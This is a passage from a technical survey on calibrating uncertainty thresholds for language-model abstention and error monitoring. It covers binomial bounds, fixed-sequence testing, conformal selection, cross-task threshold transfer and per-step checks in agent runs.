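A bound that fails for 5% of calibration sets at one threshold can fail more often when a team tests 20 thresholds and picks the best. The simplest correction is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several bounds fails is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so with 20 thresholds each is allowed a failure probability of δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025. That raises the minimum for a 10% limit from 29 error-free examples to 57. The minimum grows slowly with more thresholds, reaching 79 for 200. The team has to choose the thresholds before it looks at the errors. Dong and Shinnou suggest evenly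 spaced values or quantiles from a separate pilot sample.

A small calibration set can have too few examples to certify a threshold. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) examines scores for checking written-out reasoning, using calibration sets of 67 to 158 problems, 20 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence. Under these conditions, certifying an error rate of at most 10% among accepted examples requires 51 accepted examples with no errors, or about 195 if 5% of them are wrong. None of the calibration sets is that large. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the limit is its base error rate of 8.9%, which requires at least 58 error-free examples out of 74. The set contains about seven errors, so all of them would have to be among the 16 examples with the worst scores. This is unlikely because the score's AUROC is near 0.6.

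A team can avoid the correction for multiple tests by choosing a threshold on one part of its labelled data, freezing it, and testing it once on another part, but this leaves fewer examples for the test. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses this approach to limit two error rates at once, splitting δ between them. For one model, Gemma 2 2B, the test data contained only 22 cases relevant to one of those rates. One policy made errors in 8 of the 22, or 36%. The limit was 50%, but the policy failed because the upper bound on its error rate was 56%.

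### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing lets a team test several thresholds, using all the data at full confidence for each. The team sets the order in advance, usually from strict to loose, stops at the first threshold that fails, and uses the last one that passed.

For each threshold, the test calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors among n accepted outputs if the true error rate were exactly α. A p-value of at most δ is equivalent to an upper bound of at most α. Here is an invented example with a 10% limit and δ = 0.05:

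| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 4 | 0.024 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 8 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 17 | 0.28 |

The first three thresholds pass and the fourth fails, so the team uses 0.4. A union bound over the same four would require a p-value of at most 0.0125 for each, and none would pass.

The stopping rule makes it safe to test each threshold at the full 5%. A threshold is unsafe if its true error rate is above the limit. The procedure can return an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the probability of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds come later.

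*Learn then Test* (2021) generalizes this reasoning into a framework. Each candidate setting has a null hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit. The framework computes a p-value for each hypothesis and applies a multiple-testing method that keeps the probability of even one false rejection below δ. Two such methods are the union bound and fixed-sequence testing, and the second did considerably better in the paper's experiments. The team may then use any setting whose null hypothesis was rejected, such as the one with the highest coverage. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the framework to decide how many items to recommend, starting with a short list and lengthening it until a test fails. It credits fixed-sequence testing to a 2003 paper by Wiens.

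Testing thresholds in order from the strictest can end too early. If the strictest threshold lets only 10 calibration outputs through, it can't pass a test for a 10% error limit even with no errors, and the procedure stops before reaching any useful threshold. Wang and colleagues' rule, read literally, has this problem because it requires every stricter threshold to pass as well. A threshold that accepts only one output has an upper bound of 95% on its error rate, even if that output is correct. The rule works if many outputs share the lowest score, as often happens with semantic entropy, or if testing starts at a threshold that lets enough outputs through.

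*Learn then Test* also allows several starting points, each with an equal share of δ, so a failure at one strict threshold doesn't end the search. *I-CALM* (2026) applies this to abstention. From each starting point, it counts the accepted and wrong answers and tests the threshold. If the threshold passes, it moves to the next looser one; otherwise, it jumps to the next starting point. With four starting points and a 10% limit, the minimum rises from 29 error-free examples to 42.

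### Conformal selection

The methods above set a threshold once and apply it to later outputs one at a time. Conformal selection instead takes a whole batch of new outputs and picks out the ones to accept. As *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025) explains, it treats the task as a set of hypothesis tests. For each output, the null hypothesis is that it is wrong. In one common version, with n₀ wrong outputs in the calibration set, the p-value of a new output is

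p = (1 + number of wrong calibration outputs with a signal at or below the new one's) / (n₀ + 1)

A low p-value means the model is more certain of the new output than of almost all its known errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most αr/m, and accepts the r outputs with the lowest p-values.

This controls the false discovery rate, where a "discovery" is an accepted output. The false discovery proportion is the accepted-error rate within one batch, and the false discovery rate is its average over repeated calibration sets and batches. With a false discovery rate of 10%, 20% of the accepted outputs in one batch may still be wrong if the proportion is lower in others. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) therefore develops upper bounds on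 the proportion itself that hold at all thresholds simultaneously, so a user can compare several selections before choosing one.

Conformal selection needs many known errors. If the calibration set contains 25, the lowest possible p-value is 1/26, or about 0.038. In a batch of 200 with a target of 10%, the procedure must then accept at least 77 outputs or none. With a target of 1%, it needs at least 99 known errors before it can accept anything. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, collecting 99 errors takes about 2,000 labelled outputs. *Certified by Abstention* calls this requirement perverse, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors to calibrate on and also requires a tighter target.

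An output may have to meet two conditions, such as being correct and harmless. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* shows that running the selection separately for each condition and keeping the outputs on both lists doesn't preserve the guarantee. If each list has 100 outputs and 10 errors, and only 20 outputs appear on both, those 20 could include all the errors from both lists.

A fixed threshold can also have an average guarantee. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a method called LEC, which requires the probability that an answer is accepted and wrong to be at most α times the probability that it is accepted. LEC allows looser thresholds than COIN, but its limit holds on average over calibration sets. A team with an unlucky calibration set could exceed the limit, and LEC doesn't cap the chance of that at 5%.

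### Guaranteed thresholds for seven models

Dong and Shinnou tested Clopper–Pearson thresholds on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. They used semantic entropy over ten sampled answers as the signal. For each model they split the data in half at random 100 times, set the threshold on one half and measured the accepted-error rate and coverage on the other. These are the averages for TriviaQA, a set of factual questions:

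| Model | Base error rate | Accepted errors, 5% target | Coverage | Splits with no threshold | Accepted errors, 10% target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 | 8.6% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 3.7% | 39% | 4 | 9.1% | 83% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 3.9% | 67% | 0 | 9.2% | 93% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 | 8.6% | 57% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 | 9.0% | 94% |
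| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 3.7% | 57% | 0 | 9.0% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 | 8.8% | 100% |

With a 10% target, the achieved rates are a little below the limit, as expected from an upper bound. The models differ far more in coverage, the share of answers let through. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, 61% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's answers passed at the 10% target, but only 13% of Vicuna-13B's did.

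The number of examples needed also depends on the choice of bound. Hoeffding's inequality has a simpler formula, k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), but at 95% confidence it needs 150 error-free examples for a 10% limit and 600 for a 5% limit, instead of 29 and 59. With the 5% target on TriviaQA, Hoeffding's bound gave no threshold for six of the seven models in any of the 100 splits.

Two averages in the Clopper–Pearson results exceed the 5% target. Vicuna-7B's 5.7% on TriviaQA comes from the only split that produced a threshold, and Vicuna-13B's 5.5% on CommonsenseQA is an average over the 14 splits that produced one. When the signal is too weak for the target, calibration halves with unusually few errors are the most likely to produce a threshold. Splits without a threshold count as successes under the guarantee, so these averages alone don't contradict it.

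More seriously, the proof doesn't cover the procedure used in the experiments. The theorem applies a union bound to a list of thresholds fixed in advance. The experimental algorithm tests every observed score at the full δ and keeps the loosest that passes, even if stricter ones failed. Dong and Shinnou call this fixed-sequence testing, but that method can use the full δ for each test only because it stops at the first failure. Their results are therefore evidence that the procedure worked well on two datasets, and a team that wants the guarantee should add the stopping rule.

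The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.6, and Qwen2.5-14B's base error rate in their test was 8.8%. Wang and colleagues require 0.7. At their loosest reported limit, about 19% of the same model's accepted answers on that dataset were wrong. The tests differed in other ways too, but a threshold certified under one definition of correctness may not meet the limit under the other.

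Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set. With a 15% limit on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B's accepted-error rate was 12.6% when they calibrated on half of the data and 10.2% when they used a tenth. A smaller calibration set widens the gap between the observed rate and the upper bound, which forces a stricter threshold. If the method is valid, a team with few labels mainly loses coverage.

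Any threshold that passes the Hoeffding test also passes the Clopper–Pearson test, so Hoeffding can't really retain more correct answers. Yet in one reported result, with a 25% error limit on CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B retained 92% of its correct answers with Hoeffding and 79% with Clopper–Pearson. The scoring probably explains this, because a trial gets zero if its test error rate exceeds the limit. Clopper–Pearson thresholds give error rates closer to the limit, so more of their trials get zero.

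### Fixing how often a system abstains

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, set thresholds for a different target, the share of questions on which the model abstains. While the model writes out a maths solution, a probe estimates at every token the probability that the final answer will be right, and the system stops the model if this estimate falls below the threshold. To abstain on 30% of questions, for example, they take the lowest estimate from each solution in a held-out set and put the threshold at the 30th percentile of those values.

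Two models, with about 4 and 7 billion parameters, were tested on two sets of maths problems. For each of five training runs of the probe, the test set was halved at random 20 times, with the threshold set on one half and the abstention rate measured on the other. The average gap between the target and achieved rates was below 1.2 percentage points for every model and dataset. Both halves came from the same source, so the gap measures only how much the threshold varies from sample to sample.

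An abstention rate is much easier to hit than an error rate, because every solution counts towards it and setting the threshold requires no correctness labels once the probe has been trained. But the same abstention rate can come with very different error rates. When the system abstained on 90% of questions, about 1% of the remaining answers were wrong for both models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, 9% were wrong for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 36% for Phi-3-mini. A team with a fixed number of reviewers can use such a threshold as it is, but a team that needs to keep errors below a limit still has to label a sample of the accepted answers and compute the upper bound on their error rate.

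## Why does a threshold set on one task fail on another?

The upper bound on a threshold's error rate holds only for outputs from the same distribution as the calibration set. The bound no longer applies when a team moves the threshold to another application, and the accepted-error rate can change for several reasons. The model may make more errors there (a higher base error rate), its scores may all run higher or lower (a shift of scale), or the signal may separate wrong outputs from correct ones less well (weaker discrimination).

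Suppose the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct outputs and on 1 for wrong ones, and the system accepts every output with a signal below 0.5. It then accepts 69% of correct outputs and 31% of wrong ones. With a base error rate of 20%, coverage is 61%, and 10% of the accepted outputs are wrong. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. Its last two columns give the threshold that would bring the accepted-error rate back to 10%, and the coverage at that threshold.

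| Change | AUROC | Coverage | Accepted-error rate | Threshold for 10% | Coverage at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 61% | 10% | 0.5 | 61% |
| Half of all outputs are wrong | 0.76 | 50% | 31% | −1.3 | 5% |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 0.76 | 43% | 7% | 1.0 | 61% |
| Wrong outputs centre on 0.5, not 1 | 0.64 | 65% | 15% | −0.9 | 17% |

When half of the outputs are wrong, the threshold still accepts 69% of the correct outputs and 31% of the wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted outputs are wrong. AUROC stays at 0.76 because it compares one wrong output with one correct output, however many there are of each. A team that checked only the AUROC in its new application would not notice the increase in errors.

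The base error rate also changes what a given score means for the cost calculation. In this example, the probability q that an output is wrong depends on its signal s and on the base error rate p:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + s − 0.5

At a signal of 0.5 the last two terms cancel, so q equals p. An output at the threshold therefore has a 20% chance of being wrong in the first application and a 50% chance in the second. If a review is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 20%, the threshold in the second application should be −0.89. If nothing else has changed, a team needs only an estimate of the new base error rate to make this correction.

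A uniform shift in the scores is easier to undo, because moving the threshold by the same amount in the same direction restores the original results exactly. If every score rises by 0.5 and the threshold stays put, the accepted outputs are wrong slightly less often, but coverage falls from 61% to 43%, so the system intervenes on many more correct outputs. If every score falls by 0.5 instead, coverage rises to 77% and 13% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

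Changing the threshold can't make up for weaker discrimination. A stricter threshold brings the accepted-error rate back to 10%, but then only 17% of outputs pass. No threshold both keeps that rate at 10% and lets 61% of outputs pass.

### From school science to common misconceptions

Shen studied stated confidence in eleven open models and directly tested how thresholds set on the science questions of ARC-Challenge work on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. Shen used 200 questions from each set for calibration and kept the rest for testing, 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA.

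In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started with, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so any model that favoured the first option would have looked more accurate than it was. Shen shuffled the options, which reduced the score for always choosing the first one from 100% to 24.8%.

For five of the models, Shen set a threshold on ARC with an error budget of 20% and applied it to TruthfulQA. All five exceeded the budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The last two columns of the table show the same test after Shen fitted temperature scaling separately for each task.

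| Model | Base error rate, ARC | Base error rate, TruthfulQA | Coverage | Accepted-error rate | Coverage, rescaled | Accepted-error rate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 30.8% | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 21.5% | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2% | 49.3% | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.4% | 58.8% | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none accepted |
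| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8% | 32.9% | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

On TruthfulQA, the transferred threshold let nearly everything through for every model except Gemma 3 4B, so the accepted-error rate was almost the same as the base error rate. Both Qwen models and Gemma 3 12B were wrong less than 20% of the time on ARC, where the threshold was set, so a threshold could meet the budget there without screening anything. The models were wrong far more often on TruthfulQA, so the test mainly shows what happens when the base error rate changes.

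Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 4B were wrong more than 20% of the time on ARC, so their thresholds should have had to withhold some answers. But on TruthfulQA, their uncertainty scores had AUROCs of 0.519 and 0.527, close to chance. Gemma's threshold withheld 86% of the answers, and half of the rest were still wrong.

### What rescaling the scores can repair

Shen proves that score calibration leaves the available trade-offs unchanged. Let g be any strictly increasing map from raw confidence c to rescaled confidence. An answer passes a raw threshold t if c ≥ t, which is true exactly when g(c) ≥ g(t). So a threshold of g(t) on the rescaled scores accepts the same answers.

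Conversely, every threshold τ on the rescaled scores has an equivalent raw threshold. Let t be the lowest raw confidence in the data for which g(t) ≥ τ. Then g(c) ≥ τ exactly when c ≥ t, so the raw threshold t accepts the same answers. If no answer reaches τ, a raw threshold above the highest confidence also accepts nothing. Coverage and accepted-error rate depend only on which answers are accepted, so the same combinations of the two are available on both scales.

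Rescaling can therefore improve a transferred threshold only by moving it to a combination of error rate and share of answers accepted that was already available. It did this for Gemma 3 12B, where the accepted-error rate fell from 32.6% to 20.9%, just above the budget, but the system withheld two thirds of the answers. For Gemma 3 4B, no rescaled confidence reached the threshold, so the system accepted no answers. The results for the other three models barely changed.

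Shen attributes Llama-3.1-8B's failure to weak discrimination, and the model's AUROC of 0.519 supports that. Qwen2.5-14B's failure needs another explanation, because its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.629 and a threshold chosen on TruthfulQA's own calibration questions accepted 43.6% of its answers with an error rate of 14.2%. The ARC threshold was much looser than that one. In a case like this, a team should keep the same error budget and choose a new threshold to meet it.

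The fitted temperatures also reflect the drop in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B needed a temperature of 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, because its accuracy fell from 88% to 69% while its stated confidence stayed high. Shen also found that sharing a temperature among models gave worse calibration than fitting one for each model-task pair. Across the 14 pairs that temperature scaling could handle, the average ECE was 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with one per task and 0.072 with one per pair.

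Shen also looked for certified thresholds, applying the binomial upper bound separately to each pair of model and task. With a 20% limit, three of the 22 pairs received a certificate: Qwen2.5-14B on ARC (99.8% coverage and an 8.1% accepted-error rate in the test), Qwen2.5-7B on ARC (93.3% and 10.8%) and Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA. With a 10% limit, none did, partly because the calibration sets were small. At its test error rate on ARC, Qwen2.5-14B would make about 16 errors in 200 questions, which gives an upper bound of about 12% even before correcting for trying several thresholds.

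These results all concern confidence stated in words on multiple-choice questions. That signal was weak even when the task stayed the same, so other signals may not fail to the same degree.

### Transfer tests on entropy and activation probes

Few studies have applied tests like Shen's to token entropy or activation probes. The closest studies mostly measure how scores or false alarms change from task to task, not the accepted-error rate.

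The same model's entropy can differ greatly between tasks. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) measured entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model. When the model committed to a short answer, 10% of the values were above 0.059. When it wrote captions of up to 512 tokens, entropy was above 0.059 at 71.6% of the steps. A threshold set to trigger on a tenth of the short-answer states would therefore trigger on nearly three quarters of the captioning steps, whether or not the captions contained more errors.

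The scale also differs between models. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026), which uses entropy to decide when a model should reason at length, lists working thresholds from 10 to 39 depending on the model, and warns that they may not suit a new one. *BEACON* (2026), a hallucination detector, uses 31 input features, and the averages of 7 of them differed more than threefold between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of those seven came from the model's internals, a category that includes the kind of information uncertainty signals use.

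*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested how well activation probes and their thresholds transfer between domains, although its probes detect whether a model is complying with a request, not whether its answer is wrong. It fitted a probe and a threshold in each of 20 domains, using a model with about 1 billion parameters, and tried them in every other domain. The average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate had a median rate of 7% in other domains, and the rate at the 95th percentile of domain pairs was between 26% and 31%.

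This is a fairly clear case of a shift in scale. The probes ranked cases about as well as before, and a change in the proportion of positive cases can't affect the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from negative cases. The scores of the negative cases must therefore have moved relative to the threshold.

Probes can also get worse at telling cases apart on a new task. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes that, again, detect something other than uncertainty, in this case risky content. Their AUROC was at least 0.996 on a broad contrast between risky and harmless cases, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on a set of matched pairs. Even with new thresholds chosen on the matched pairs, cross-validated error rates were 23% to 33%.

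*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trains detectors of medical hallucinations on a model's neurons. With BioMistral-7B, a detector trained on artificially generated questions from PubMedQA had a quality score of 0.954 on that dataset but 0.474 on MedQA, which contains medical licensing exam questions. A detector trained on MedQA itself scored only 0.661 there, so part of the drop occurs because MedQA's errors are harder to detect. In such cases, the team needs a better detector for the new task before it chooses a threshold.

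A difference in error rates between tasks can distort the test of whether a threshold transfers. *HalluScan* (2026) set hallucination thresholds in one domain and tested them in others, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged outputs that are wrong with the share of wrong outputs that the system flags. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations scored 0.82 to 0.85 in similar domains and 0.06 on commonsense questions. But 93% of the outputs on scientific questions were hallucinations, compared with 2.5% on commonsense questions. Flagging every output would score 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the commonsense questions. The F1 scores therefore depend mostly on how common errors were, as *HalluScan* acknowledges.

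### Thresholds that did transfer

Some thresholds still roughly meet their target error rates on new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact and tested them on FactScore, another benchmark of long factual texts. Averaged over models, the error rates on FactScore were broadly in line with the targets, though worse than on LongFact. The similarity between the two tasks probably helped.

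A conservative threshold can also still work when the data change. *CARE* (2026), a method for checking medical summaries, tested its thresholds for detecting omissions on datasets other than the ones they were set on. The violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. Violation rates had been well below the limit on the original data, and *CARE* notes that the thresholds were inefficient on the new data. Its formal guarantee doesn't cover such transfers.

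The error rate can also stay the same while coverage changes. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave a model 18 frames from each video and then only 6. A threshold chosen with 18 frames produced an accepted-error rate of 9.4% and coverage of 63.7%. With 6 frames, the same threshold produced 9.3% and 53.7%. The model's confidence apparently fell along with the evidence. The 9.3% is a rough estimate because it is based on about 15 errors.

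*OmniDecisionBench* (2026) tuned thresholds on a group of datasets, with a target accepted-error rate of 5%, and tested them on datasets outside the group. On its Choice tasks, three models had accepted-error rates of 5.40% to 5.75% and coverage of 75% to 82%. When the data were held out differently, coverage fell to 11–29%, and accepted-error rates on the same tasks rose to 6–11%.

Even where the overall error rate stayed near 5%, it varied by type of task. It was below 2% for charts and for reading text in images, but 10% to 12% for questions that required knowledge or a general understanding of an image. Users who mostly ask such questions would see about twice the target error rate.

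### When one application needs several thresholds

A single application can also contain this variety. Shen's proof applies when one map rescales all outputs. Rescaling each group of outputs with its own map can change the order of outputs from different groups, which can improve the trade-off between coverage and errors. Using one map per group with a single threshold is equivalent to setting a separate threshold on each group's raw scores.

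Suppose, with the same normal distributions, that half of the outputs come from a group with a 20% error rate and half from a group with a 50% error rate. If the threshold is 0.5 for the first group and −0.89 for the second, an output exactly at its group's threshold has a 20% chance of being wrong. Together, these thresholds accept 36% of the outputs, and 10.6% of the accepted outputs are wrong. With a single threshold that accepts the same share, 14.1% would be wrong. Separate thresholds give this gain only if the team knows both groups' error rates and the groups really differ.

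*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) tested separate thresholds for a system whose budget allows it to check only some of its outputs, for instance by running tests on code. The system combined three measures based on token probabilities into one signal, divided it by the estimated cost of checking the output, and checked the outputs with the highest ratios. With one threshold, it chose among all outputs under a shared budget. To test separate thresholds, Yang sorted the outputs into four groups by estimated cost and checked those with the highest ratios in each group.

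The hit rate is the share of checked outputs that turn out to be wrong. With a budget covering 10% of the total checking cost, separate thresholds raised LLaMA3-8B's hit rate from 71.2% to 88.2% on MBPP, a set of 500 short programming problems. With the same budget, they lowered Qwen3-8B's hit rate from 52.4% to 32.2% on 5,000 maths problems from MATH. Checking at random would have had a hit rate of 24.2%.

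For Qwen3-8B on MBPP, where separate thresholds helped, Yang gives figures for each cost group with a 20% budget:

| Estimated cost of checking | Wrong outputs | Checked, one threshold | Checked, four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 42% | 31% | 19% |
| Second quarter | 50% | 22% | 21% |
| Third quarter | 58% | 19% | 22% |
| Highest quarter | 71% | 15% | 19% |

Dividing by cost had made the single threshold select more low-cost outputs, which were wrong less often. The four thresholds corrected this. With 125 problems in each quarter and the same budget cap, Yang's figures imply that the single threshold led to about 107 checks, which found 64 errors, while the four thresholds led to about 101 checks, which also found 64. The hit rate rose only because the system checked fewer correct outputs.

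Yang attributes the gains mainly to the signal working better in some cost groups than in others, but the evidence for that is thin. On MBPP, the variance of the four correlations between signal and error was 0.0025, 0.0035 and 0.0065 for the three models. With 125 outputs per group, chance alone would produce a variance of roughly 0.008 even if the signal worked equally well in every group. The differences in base error rate, which ranges from 42% to 71% in the table, are much too large to be chance.

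On MATH, splitting the outputs into groups forced Qwen3-8B's system to use part of a small checking budget in every group, when checking the most suspicious outputs overall would have worked better. More groups made this worse. In a separate run with a 10% budget, the hit rate fell from 53% with one group to 43% with two, 32% with four and 26% with eight. With a 50% budget, where the system had to check many outputs that were less suspicious anyway, four groups gave a gain of 2 points.

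Because the result can go either way, Yang proposes a warm-up test, called Heterogeneity-Gated Allocation, to decide whether to split. It uses half of the data, with known outcomes, and switches to separate thresholds only if all of these conditions hold:

- The variance of the correlations between signal and error across the cost groups is at least 0.002.
- The highest and lowest error rates among the groups differ by at least 3 percentage points.
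- Separate thresholds do at least as well as a single one on the warm-up data.

With a 20% budget, the test selected separate thresholds for all three models on MBPP and a single threshold for both models on MATH. With a 10% budget, it kept Qwen3-8B's hit rate on MATH at 52.5%, whereas separate thresholds would have lowered it to 33.0%. It also preserved most of LLaMA3-8B's gain on MBPP.

The third condition, the direct comparison, probably decides most cases, because half of MBPP is only 250 problems, or about 62 per group, and in groups that small chance alone will usually satisfy the first two conditions. A team can use the third condition alone by trying both policies on labelled data and splitting only if that helps. It should also include a random split as a control. In Yang's comparison on one setting, the hit rate was 60.4% with a single threshold, 64.4% with groups by cost, 59.0%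 with random groups and 47.1% with groups by signal strength.

Some applications also need separate thresholds to keep every group of users within the error budget. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used the negative log-likelihood of the chosen option as the uncertainty signal on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups changed between calibration and testing, a single threshold let at least one group exceed the budget in up to 47% of trials.

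Salem and colleagues set thresholds at several levels, such as all questions, one domain, and questions of one difficulty within that domain. The system tries the most specific threshold first. If that rejects an answer, a broader threshold may still accept it. The cases that reach a broader threshold are harder than average, so they calibrate it only on the calibration examples that the narrower thresholds have rejected.

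With a separate threshold for each group, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B had no violations in 500 trials on ARC, but coverage was 22 to 37 points lower than with one threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, separate thresholds made Qwen3-4B abstain from every question. Each threshold also needs its own labelled examples and must be certified at a higher confidence level. Certifying a 10% error limit across five groups with 95% confidence overall takes at least 44 error-free accepted examples per group, compared with 29 for a single threshold.

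### Thresholds relative to the model's own uncertainty

Another way to handle different tasks is to compare each score with the model's other scores. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in GUARD, a method for correcting a model while it reasons. GUARD checks the first token after each paragraph break or similar boundary, and intervenes if that token's entropy is higher than 90% of the token entropies so far in the same run.

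The system then generates three continuations of 200 tokens each. One continues normally, one starts with "Wait," and one starts with "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. Once the model has used 80% of its token allowance, the system stops branching and ends the reasoning as soon as the model is about to write "Wait".

GUARD raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on eight maths, science and coding benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. Two rival methods with fixed entropy thresholds, EAGer and DTS, scored 53.7% and 48.5%. Zhu and colleagues took the DTS threshold from work on a single maths contest, AIME, and applied it to every benchmark. DTS raised accuracy from 33.3% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, but lowered it from 87.5% to 64.8% on MATH500, a broader set of maths problems.

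A threshold that suits one task but not another could produce that pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate the threshold. EAGer and DTS also branch and choose among answers differently. GUARD without its late-stage control scored 53.0%, so much of its advantage depends on something other than the relative trigger. A fair test would run GUARD twice, once with the 90% rule and once with a fixed entropy threshold that triggers equally often.

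A relative threshold adjusts for scale. In the example with normal distributions, suppose the system always accepts the 61% of outputs with the lowest signals. If every signal rises by 0.5, the threshold also rises by 0.5, and the accepted-error rate stays at 10%. But if half of the outputs are wrong, their higher signals push the threshold up to 0.83, and 35% of the accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 31% under the fixed threshold. With weaker discrimination, the rate is 15% under either threshold.

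The same weakness applies to a single run. If a model is highly uncertain throughout, GUARD triggers only when the entropy rises above an already high level, while small rises can trigger it if the model is confident throughout. The rescaling that *BEACON* proposes for new models, based on 50 to 100 unlabelled examples, has a similar problem, because without labels it is impossible to tell whether a higher average score comes from a different scale or from more errors.

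Someone also has to choose the percentile. GUARD's average accuracy was 58.0% with a cut-off of 85% and 54.8% with a cut-off of 95%. Zhu and colleagues report that 90% worked best, but they compared the settings on the same benchmarks they use for their main results, so 90% may do less well on other tasks.

Alvi and colleagues compute a risk score from LLaVA's hidden state and, when the score is too high, adjust the state so that the description relies more on the image. They set the threshold at the 80th percentile of risk scores on a calibration set of correct answers only, so it should trigger on about 20% of correct states. In the normal example, a threshold of this type would follow a shift in scale but would not loosen when errors became more common. The accepted-error rate would still rise to 31%, and setting the threshold requires labels.

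Alvi and colleagues also tested an adaptive version that lowers the threshold after a high-entropy token. The unmodified model named an absent object in 53.0% of its captions. The original fixed threshold triggered on 21% of steps and reduced this to 32.0%. The adaptive version triggered on 58% of steps and reached 29.0%, while a looser fixed threshold that also triggered on 58% reached 30.5%. Half of the 3-point improvement therefore came from intervening more often. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the other 1.5 points could be noise. When Alvi and colleagues applied the method to a second model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, they estimated the threshold and the entropy range from scratch.

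## How is a threshold set when it is checked at every step?

An agent that edits files or browses the web may take dozens of steps to finish one task. A system that checks its uncertainty signal after every step therefore has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. If the steps are independent and the signal crosses the threshold on 5% of correct steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 correct steps is

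1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

To keep false alarms to 5% of correct 20-step runs, the false alarm rate per step has to be 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%. Longer runs need a lower rate, because at 0.26% per step a correct run of 100 steps has a 23% chance of a false alarm.

Steps within a run are rarely independent. Suppose one correct run in ten involves unfamiliar software, and half the steps in those runs cross the threshold, while no steps in other runs do. The false-alarm rate per step is still 5%, but only about 10% of correct runs have a false alarm. The union bound, applied to 20 steps instead of 20 thresholds, allows a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per step. This keeps the share of correct runs with a false alarm at or below 5%, however the steps depend on each other. But if false alarms cluster in a few runs, the resulting threshold is much stricter than necessary, and the system misses failures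 it could have caught.

A team can avoid the problem by using whole runs to set the threshold. It records the highest signal in each successful run and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values. About 5% of successful runs then cross the threshold at least once, whether or not the steps within a run are independent. Davidov and colleagues did much the same by taking the lowest estimate from each maths solution. The sample size is now the number of runs, so 1,000 steps from 20 runs count as 20 examples. A 5% limit, which required at least 59 error-free examples, now requires at least 59 successful runs without an alarm.

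### Adding up small signs of trouble

The highest signal in a run comes from a single step, but a failing run may look only slightly worse than usual for a long time. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, picks up this pattern. At each step t, the system does the following:

1. It standardises each signal by subtracting the signal's average over successful runs and dividing by its standard deviation. If low values of a signal mean trouble, it also reverses the sign.
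2. It adds the standardised signals to get a score, Sₜ.
3. It adds Sₜ to the running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, k.
4. If the total is below zero, it resets it to zero.
5. If the total has reached the threshold, it raises an alarm.

As a formula, the running total is

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − k)

Here is an invented run with two signals. In successful runs, token entropy averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the output per step averages 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 100. The allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 4.

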